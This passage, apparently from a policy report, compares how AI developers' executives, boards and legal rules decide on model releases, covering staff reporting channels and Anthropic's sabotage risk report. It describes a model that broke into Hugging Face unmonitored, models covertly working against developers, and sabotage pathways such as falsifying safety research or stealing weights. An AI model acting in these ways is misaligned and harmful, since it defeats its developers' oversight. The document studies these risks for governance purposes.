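| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' precautions, and to delay as needed until it does |
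| Strong evidence shows that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, although it would "strongly consider" pausing. The racing models described earlier predict that the pressure to cut safety is greatest in this same situation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

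The old promise was weaker in practice than it looked, because the board could amend the policy and Anthropic's own staff decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. It added that crossing the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Management thus already had wide discretion over whether the condition for stopping applied. Version 3.0 also gave management discretion over what to do when the condition does apply.

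That discretion can also lead to more caution. Version 3.1 made explicit in April that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented November's delay to its next model as such a voluntary step.

### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board

OpenAI set up its system in December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, summarises the first version. That version limited deployment and development according to a model's level of risk. It also created a Preparedness team to measure dangerous abilities and a Safety Advisory Group to review the results. The chief executive, or someone they named, would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

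In September 2024 OpenAI gave part of the board's role to a Safety and Security Committee. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. Zico Kolter chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All four also sat on the full board, so it was unclear how independent the committee was. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a former member.

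The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept the earlier arrangement, in which the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards for a model, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. The framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Leadership makes the final decision within management on what counts as sufficient.

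The Safety Advisory Group therefore has less formal power than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because the chief executive can reject its advice and go ahead. But an objection that several senior people put on record is harder to ignore than one from a single officer, and if the chief executive overrules it, the board committee has an obvious reason to ask why.

OpenAI's committee can delay any major release over safety concerns, but Anthropic's Trust has a vote only when the marginal risk argument plays a major role. If OpenAI's committee does nothing, the release goes ahead, whereas a marginal risk report at Anthropic remains unapproved if either the board or the Trust does nothing. Anthropic's arrangement protects better against inattention and against briefings that leave out bad news, because directors who have to vote have more reason to ask questions first.

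### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It classes a single incident as severe if a model materially contributes to it and it causes more than 50 deaths or $1bn in damage. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight.

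Its sixth section assigns responsibility to companies rather than to people, which gives regulators a legal entity to hold responsible. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, where its board oversees the risks. The section refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides on deployment.

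Elsewhere, the document sets rules for the decision itself. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes a justification, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and on outside experts where available. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being valid. In the hospital example, one such condition would be evidence that people whose accounts the company had closed could easily open new ones. The tester's memo would then show that the justification no longer held, and the chief executive would have agreed in advance that this could happen.

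The hospital finding fits OpenAI's framework better than Anthropic's policy, because OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of hacking ability. The second tier includes models that remove bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI describes the choice of tier as a "holistic" judgement based on all the available evidence, not on test scores alone. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

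OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Preparedness and the company's executives, among others, can propose them. OpenAI presents material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes them with reasons within 30 days. The framework does not require either body to approve them. Anthropic's board approves every change to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Trust.

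Three months after publishing the new framework, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its older Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the older framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Under any policy based on thresholds, the people with the right to stop a model may never get to exercise that right if the company does not realise how capable the model is.

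The rules were still changing that autumn. In September OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices for safety cases, and in November it wrote that its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The group's role was not optional in this way under the 2025 framework. But the November text is a blog post, and its wording may just be loose. If the rewritten framework used the same words, somebody would have to decide which findings the group sees.

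OpenAI has also brought in people who can challenge its assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get what OpenAI called "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Apollo would study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR would assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The four organisations will investigate and publish, but ITPro does not mention a right to block anything. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

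### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered the newspaper's account on 17 August and added the company's response the next day.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. A company can move most of a team's members or duties elsewhere and keep a smaller team under the same name, and people could describe that either way. Neither account establishes that this happened.

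The dispute matters because the Safety Advisory Group can recommend safeguards only on the basis of tests that someone has run and written up, which OpenAI created the Preparedness team to do. If the testers now report to the managers responsible for launching models, the advisers could receive weaker findings even though the formal decision rights are unchanged. If the work has moved to another safety team with the same independence, little has changed. Publishing a list of who now writes the capability assessments, and whom they report to, would do more to settle the dispute than agreeing on whether the team was "disbanded".

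### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an early-warning level for a dangerous ability, and corporate governance bodies review and approve the plan. The framework lists Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of these bodies. Because these are only examples, an outsider cannot tell which council would decide on a particular model, or whether a senior executive could overrule it. For models that reach a threshold, a governance body must also find the safety case adequate before general release. This appears to give the body the power to block a release, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether it had worked that way for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

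Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, gives the decision to a leadership team. After staff have assessed the residual risk, the team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 provides for "risk owners", each responsible for managing a particular risk. Naming an owner makes it clear whom a tester should write to, but not whether the owner can stop a launch that the chief executive wants.

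Anthropic and OpenAI describe their procedures in enough detail for a comparison:

| Decision right | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Internal specialists | Safety staff; the 2023 framework created the Preparedness team for this |
| Challenges | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders; formal outside review if the Trust asks | The Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts as needed |
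| Approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the marginal risk argument plays a major role | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Is told | The board and the Trust, with the internal comments; at least 200 employees see the full report | The board's Safety and Security Committee; the full board through periodic briefings |
| Can delay or reverse | No express right over an approved report, beyond the board's general power over management | The committee can delay a release; the board can reverse a decision |
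| Changes the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | Legal oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework; two boards see material ones |

The figure of 200 employees in the Anthropic column reflects a recent cut in access to the full report. Before version 3.4 of the policy, all staff with ordinary clearance could read it. They now get a copy with minimal redactions, because Anthropic decided some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. The company also has channels for staff to report breaches of the policy.

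### How outsiders have graded the policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Some of the lowest scores were on matters covered in the table above. The median score for having an executive risk officer, a senior manager who manages risk and does not also run a product, was 0 per cent, which means at least seven companies scored nothing. Seven companies scored 0 per cent on internal audit, a team that checks for the board whether management is following its own rules.

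These scores measure only what companies have written down. A company with a capable risk officer would score zero if its policy didn't mention the role, and a company could raise its score just by adding a paragraph. Criteria from banking or aviation are also based on the assumption that a separate risk function works better than safety staff who sit close to the research, which nobody has tested at an AI developer. The zeros are still informative, because a risk officer or an audit team costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and a company that had one would have every reason to mention it.

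The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Some of Anthropic's later changes, such as the Trust's power to request an outside review, would probably earn marks on criteria like these. The policy's yearly outside check was already in place before the study, but it covers only whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

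The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, assesses companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades in several areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+. Experts can notice problems that a checklist misses, such as a policy that meets every criterion but that no one could enforce. But their grades are harder to reproduce, and a company may do better than an equally careful one because it answered the questionnaire more fully. The overall grade also combines decision rights with matters such as safety research and harm from current products, so it is a poor guide to who can stop a launch.

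### How much discretion executives should have

The first argument for discretion is that detailed rules go out of date quickly. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. After a year the company found that this led teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and it disclosed that one round had finished three days late because staff were improving it. The next version extended the interval to six months. By 2026 the company had also stopped specifying fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it had come to consider them too rigid. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about a framework less than three years old. A rule that forces a pause over a harmless technicality also wastes time and encourages staff to look for ways around it.

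Amodei has also continued to make the argument from competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On this view, executives need room to weigh the influence they would lose by stopping against the danger from their own model.

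Critics reply that a promise is most useful when a company would prefer to break it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relates an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI policy group. Among other complaints, Calvin said version 3.0 had abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that a separate compliance document put no binding limits on internal deployment. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying a model and adopting strict filters against biological misuse. thezvi accepted that these were substantial, but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

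Amodei's list is evidence about the character of the current leadership, but it does not answer the objection that a policy should also work under a worse chief executive, or under the same one with less money and a closer rival. The 2024 review is a small example of this problem. Anthropic missed its own deadline, judged that the lapse posed minimal risk, and then relaxed the deadline. Each step may have been right, and the company did publish the lapse. But the same management broke the rule, assessed the breach and proposed the new rule, and it would follow the same procedure for a serious breach.

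Much of this disagreement goes away if the rules treat stopping and going ahead differently. The argument that rules become outdated supports letting executives stop a model whenever something worries them, including things the policy's writers didn't foresee. It is a much weaker reason to let them go ahead alone when their own staff say the risk is high. A policy could let either the chief executive or a safety officer halt a model, but require the agreement of people outside management to continue over a serious objection. Anthropic's rule for marginal risk arguments already does this for one kind of reasoning. Extending it to every objection from the safety officer or internal reviewers would still leave executives free to respond quickly to danger.

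The drawbacks would be false alarms and delay, which the earlier example showed can be large. Outside approvers would also need enough time and knowledge to judge the objection, or they would approve whatever management sent them. The argument from competition would still apply, because a company whose trustees refuse approval falls behind its rivals.

Anthropic's answer to that last problem is rules that bind every developer. Its policy recommends that third parties, ideally backed by governments, decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Amodei's November essay outlines similar legislation, with mandatory testing and limits on models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Such a law would take part of the decision away from chief executives, including Amodei. A company can support the law and still refuse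 to stop alone, because it objects to losing ground to rivals that continue. Anthropic's executives could accept a wider veto for the Trust without waiting for a law, but version 3.4 does not offer one.

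## Legal duties, reporting channels and what staff say about being heard

American and European lawmakers have so far let AI developers decide whether to release their models, but have begun to regulate what happens before that decision. California now requires the largest developers to pass certain staff warnings to their officers and directors, though a law cannot make them believe the warnings. Outsiders depend mostly on what staff say to judge whether leaders listen, and much of that comes from people who have quit.

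### What California requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties that affect leadership apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500m in the previous year.

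Outsiders cannot always tell which companies meet those tests, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) reported that in late January only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and that only OpenAI was known to have passed the revenue threshold as well. That count probably understates how many companies the law covers, because Anthropic says in its own policy that it meets SB 53's requirements through separate compliance documents.

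SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the governance practices that ensure staff carry out these processes. SB 53 does not specify who should make the decision, and it does not require a safety case. Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to write one that is easy to comply with.

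Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries, but they may affect what executives hear. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a careful executive would check with the testers before the summary goes out.

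Developers have a shorter deadline for critical safety incidents, which they must report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Someone in the company has to decide whether an event meets that description, and a legal deadline makes it harder for a middle manager to delay the decision.

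### The staff channel under SB 53

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

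Quarterly reporting to officers and directors deals directly with the loss of warnings between layers of management, but a report filed shortly before a launch may not reach them in time. If directors receive reports every 13 weeks and an employee files one at a random point in that cycle, six weeks before a launch, the chance that the directors see it before the launch is 6 in 13, or about 46 per cent. The law allows a company to share reports sooner but does not require it to, even when a report is urgent. The officers and directors do not have to reply to a report or record what they thought of it.

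The tester in the hospital example would probably be a covered employee, but her finding might not qualify as a catastrophic risk. The law limits that term to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who uses the model's advice to break into a hospital directs the attack himself, so the attack may not meet that last condition. The tester would have a stronger case if the company's framework promised safeguards against such attacks, because she could then report a breach of the framework.

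The sign-up team member who knows how weak the card checks are would probably not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects staff who aren't covered employees if they report a violation. An outside red-teamer is not an employee, so the new channel need not be open to them.

SB 53 gives covered employees unusually strong protection against retaliation. An employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, unrelated reasons. A court can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether it would deter other staff from reporting. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with recognising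 that staff need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. The protection covers reports to managers, certain colleagues, the state's Attorney General and federal authorities, but the section does not similarly protect going to a newspaper or signing an open letter.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and that later amendments brought it close to California's law. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same size thresholds as California's law and nearly the same list of topics for the framework. It requires developers to describe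 "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California's law requires only a description of their approach. New York also sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company could therefore comply with the act while its directors learned about internal risks only from management.

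Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it too takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent firm from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls, including how it appoints the senior people responsible for carrying out the rules and gives them authority. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

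That clause about empowerment could let auditors find out whether risk officers have real power, which the written policies leave unclear. Auditors could ask whether a risk officer has ever refused a launch, whom the officer reports to and who can dismiss the officer. They might also only confirm that the job exists. Like the yearly review that Anthropic already commissions, the audit is mainly about compliance.

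The main provisions of the Illinois and California staff channels are nearly identical, including the monthly updates and the quarterly sharing with officers and directors, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as stronger. California's law is stronger on enforcement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that it lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, while Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their new laws. Illinois's list of violations that carry a penalty also omits the staff channel, so a company that never passed reports to its directors might escape a penalty, unless a court treated those reports as documents that the law required it to transmit. Illinois's older Whistleblower Act still applies.

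The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1m per violation, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. New York and Illinois allow up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for each later one. In the earlier release example, the company would still have shipped if a $3m fine had been certain. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost it far more.

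### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can comply by following the Act's Code of Practice or in another way, and that the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs describe its safety chapter as a voluntary tool for providers of these models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

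The safety chapter goes further than the American laws in specifying who inside a company should do what. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. One accepted arrangement gives oversight to a board committee and ownership to executives such as the heads of research and product. An executive who does not run research or product supports and monitors their work, and an internal auditor or similar person checks that the arrangements are adequate. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Most of the company policies that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 had no independent executive in the support and monitoring role.

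The chapter also has a rule on risk culture. Its examples of a healthy culture include room for staff to challenge decisions, reporting channels that people use and that lead to action, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company does not have to show all of these, but they are more useful to a regulator than a statement that the company values openness, because each one leaves records that someone can check.

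Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but the Commission can fine a provider that breaches the underlying duties in the AI Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with $20bn in turnover, the maximum would be $600m, which is enough to affect the choice in the release example.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading technology firms agreed that the firms would police themselves with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. An auditor who reports to a board committee would give directors information that management had not selected. But the accord has no legal force, so a company can withdraw or do the minimum.

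| Rule | In force | Whom it binds | Effect on leadership | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Officers and directors receive staff reports quarterly | Up to $1m per violation; covered employees can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Same thresholds | Framework must cover governance and internal use | Up to $1m, then $3m |
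| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Same thresholds | Quarterly staff reports; auditors assess senior staff's powers | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| EU Code of Practice | Since 2025; enforcement of the underlying Act since August 2026 | Companies that signed | Separate oversight and risk roles; rules on risk culture | Fines only for breaching the AI Act |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, auditor, board committee | None |

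### A report through Anthropic's channel

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets up a channel specifically for complaints that the company may not be following the policy. An engineer might use it after finding that a team has switched off a monitoring system described in the latest risk report and that nobody has recorded the change. This may be a breach, because Anthropic has promised either to keep its practices in line with its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy departures.

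The engineer writes a report, either signed or anonymous. Several people can receive it, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the engineer thinks the officer approved the change, the possible recipients must include a board member. An employee who expects one recipient to suppress the report can therefore send it to another.

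Anthropic then has to investigate promptly and document the report and its findings. If the engineer is right, the company must also take proportionate corrective action. The board hears about the report in a quarterly update even if the investigators reject it. If they confirm the breach and it involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may tell the public. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to protect the engineer from retaliation.

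The policy does not specify who investigates, how soon "promptly" is or how much detail the board gets. An update could quote the engineer or consist only of "three reports, none substantiated". Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to a board member, but the policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who also approves risk reports. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the engineer what happened. For reports within its scope, SB 53 partly fills these gaps by requiring monthly updates and by not allowing an accused officer to receive the report.

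The noncompliance channel is also little help to an employee who thinks Anthropic followed its policy but reached the wrong conclusion. If the chief executive reads a warning about a model and approves the risk report anyway, nobody has broken the policy. The employee can comment on the draft, and Anthropic sends those comments to the board, but there would be no noncompliance to investigate. SB 53's channel is wider because it also accepts reports of serious danger where no one has broken a rule.

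### What other developers publish

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, and its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 directs staff to it if they suspect a breach or have concerns about how the company applies the framework. Like Anthropic, OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct confirmed breaches. It also runs an anonymous hotline, but the framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's quarterly updates to the board on every complaint. For directors, that difference matters more than the hotline, because a hotline alone does not show employees who will hear their concerns.

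The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Publishing the policy lets outsiders look for gaps, but it doesn't show how often staff use the channel. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 mentions protection for employees who report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Such a report might lead a regulator to contact the company before its chief executive has heard of the problem.

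A reporting channel is also of little use to people who have agreed not to speak. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have existed and that he was embarrassed by it. The company then released former employees from the agreements. In its current policy, Anthropic promises that non-disparagement clauses will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist.

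### Resignations, letters and testimony

The best-known complaint about not being heard came from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with leadership about the company's priorities and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

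By Leike's own account, OpenAI's leaders had heard his case for a long time and given the resources to other work, so they seem to have considered his warnings and decided other work mattered more. An anonymous hotline would not have helped him, but a rule reserving computing power for safety research might have, if he could have enforced it. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023.

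A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism over risk, to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. SB 53 later made part of the request for an anonymous route law for the largest developers, but it did not adopt the request about staff who go public.

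Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees all signed anonymously. Anonymity protects people who are afraid, but it makes it harder for readers to know how close the signatories were to the decisions they criticised.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a former director, testified in Musk v. OpenAI in October 2025 about a 52-page memo he had written before the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever said he sent it only to the independent directors because he feared that Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions disappear. A junior tester might well hesitate to write to a chief executive whom even a director thought he had to bypass.

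Sutskever's testimony also shows that back channels can pass on unverified claims. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he acknowledged that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. The dispute was more about Altman's honesty as a manager than about any safety finding. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

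Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Giving up money makes it more credible that he believes his warning. It does not show that Anthropic's leaders refused to listen to him, since people can also leave a company that hears their objections but decides to continue.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

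Protest resignations and signed letters don't show how many staff feel ignored, because the people who speak out are not a representative sample. Ten public complaints could come from a company where 100 people feel ignored and one in ten speaks out, or from one where 500 feel ignored and one in fifty does. The same applies to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, because its list of signatories omits people who agreed but were afraid to sign and people who read it and disagreed.

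Current staff have several reasons to stay silent. They may own shares whose value depends on the next launch, or they may have signed confidentiality agreements. Some will have seen a colleague lose a job and may fear losing their own, a fear that Korbak, Wang and Balesni described after OpenAI dismissed them. Others stay because their managers listen, and they have little reason to say so publicly. Former staff can speak more freely, but they may know less about recent changes, and some now work for a competitor. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

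An anonymous survey of everyone who works on safety would be better evidence, and the EU's Code lists such surveys as a sign of a healthy culture. The response rate matters a great deal. If 60 per cent of staff answer and 80 per cent of those feel comfortable raising concerns, the figure for all staff could be anywhere from 48 to 88 per cent. Questions about events would also be more useful than questions about comfort. A company could ask whether staff had raised a risk finding in the past year, who received it, and whether anyone told them what happened next.

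From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals of the covered employees' reports it has reviewed. The totals will leave out warnings that stayed inside a company, so a developer whose executives deal with every concern and one whose staff are too frightened to report anything could both count as zero.

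## Safety cases and risk reports that leadership has been given

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic published a report of about 60 pages, which concluded that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4 causing a catastrophe through sabotage. The company used "sabotage" to mean harm that a model sets out to do itself, such as falsifying the results of safety research or stealing a copy of its own software. The report did not cover models flattering users or helping people build weapons, because those problems need different tests and safeguards.

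*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses a report that Bowman wrote with other Anthropic researchers. He described it as the first document from a leading developer that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro dealt with a similar danger, so whether Anthropic was first depends on how strictly one defines a safety case. The researchers preferred the weaker term "risk report" because, Bowman explained, a safety case in other industries implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not yet have.

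### The argument about Claude Opus 4

The researchers had planned to make three largely separate arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would notice and stop an attempt. Separate arguments are useful because if one is wrong, another may still hold. If each had a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong only once in 1,000 times.

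In practice, none of the three arguments was strong enough. Bowman said that current models, if nobody monitored them, could already "do a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign aims, but he could not rule out that something in one conversation would make a model act out of character and give it a chance to do damage. The argument from control needed monitoring and response systems that no leading developer had fully built. In the invented figures above, losing the capability argument alone raises the chance of error from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The chance rises further if the other two arguments can fail for the same reason, for example because a model hides both its aims and its actions.

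The researchers instead listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Each began with one critical action by the model, such as tampering with safety experiments, stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or sabotaging decisions in government. They collected a few dozen smaller claims about the model's behaviour and the company's defences, such as that a particular monitor would intervene under particular conditions. For each pathway, they then wrote a couple of pages arguing that those claims together showed the risk was low.

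This approach lets a reader check one pathway at a time, but the conclusion also depends on whether the list of pathways is complete. The researchers kept revising the list until they felt reasonably confident that ruling out these nine would rule out sabotage more broadly. The argument would not cover a danger that starts with a tenth kind of action. The risks also add up. If each pathway had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the total could be as high as nine in 1,000.

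The nine arguments were not independent either. Bowman gave the example of a problem with file permissions, the settings that control who can open or change a file. Nobody had been tracking it, and it turned out to be essential to the argument on two or three of the pathways. An executive who sees nine arguments might assume that one mistake would weaken only one of them.

Most of the researchers' work over the last few months was interviewing hundreds of people about who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast the person responsible would react. An executive would find this part of the report the hardest to get elsewhere, because tests of the model cannot show whether anyone would respond to an alert. However, interviews mostly record what people expect to happen. Until a drill or a real event tests them, those expectations are default assumptions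 about what the organisation would do.

### Two reviews and a late report

Two groups checked the work. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which is separate from the authors, had access to all the same information. It checked the facts, redid some of the analysis and wrote a critique. METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, read a longer, unredacted version and could ask many parts of the company for information directly. It took several attempts to settle what METR should ask for, which files it should see and what kind of response it should write.

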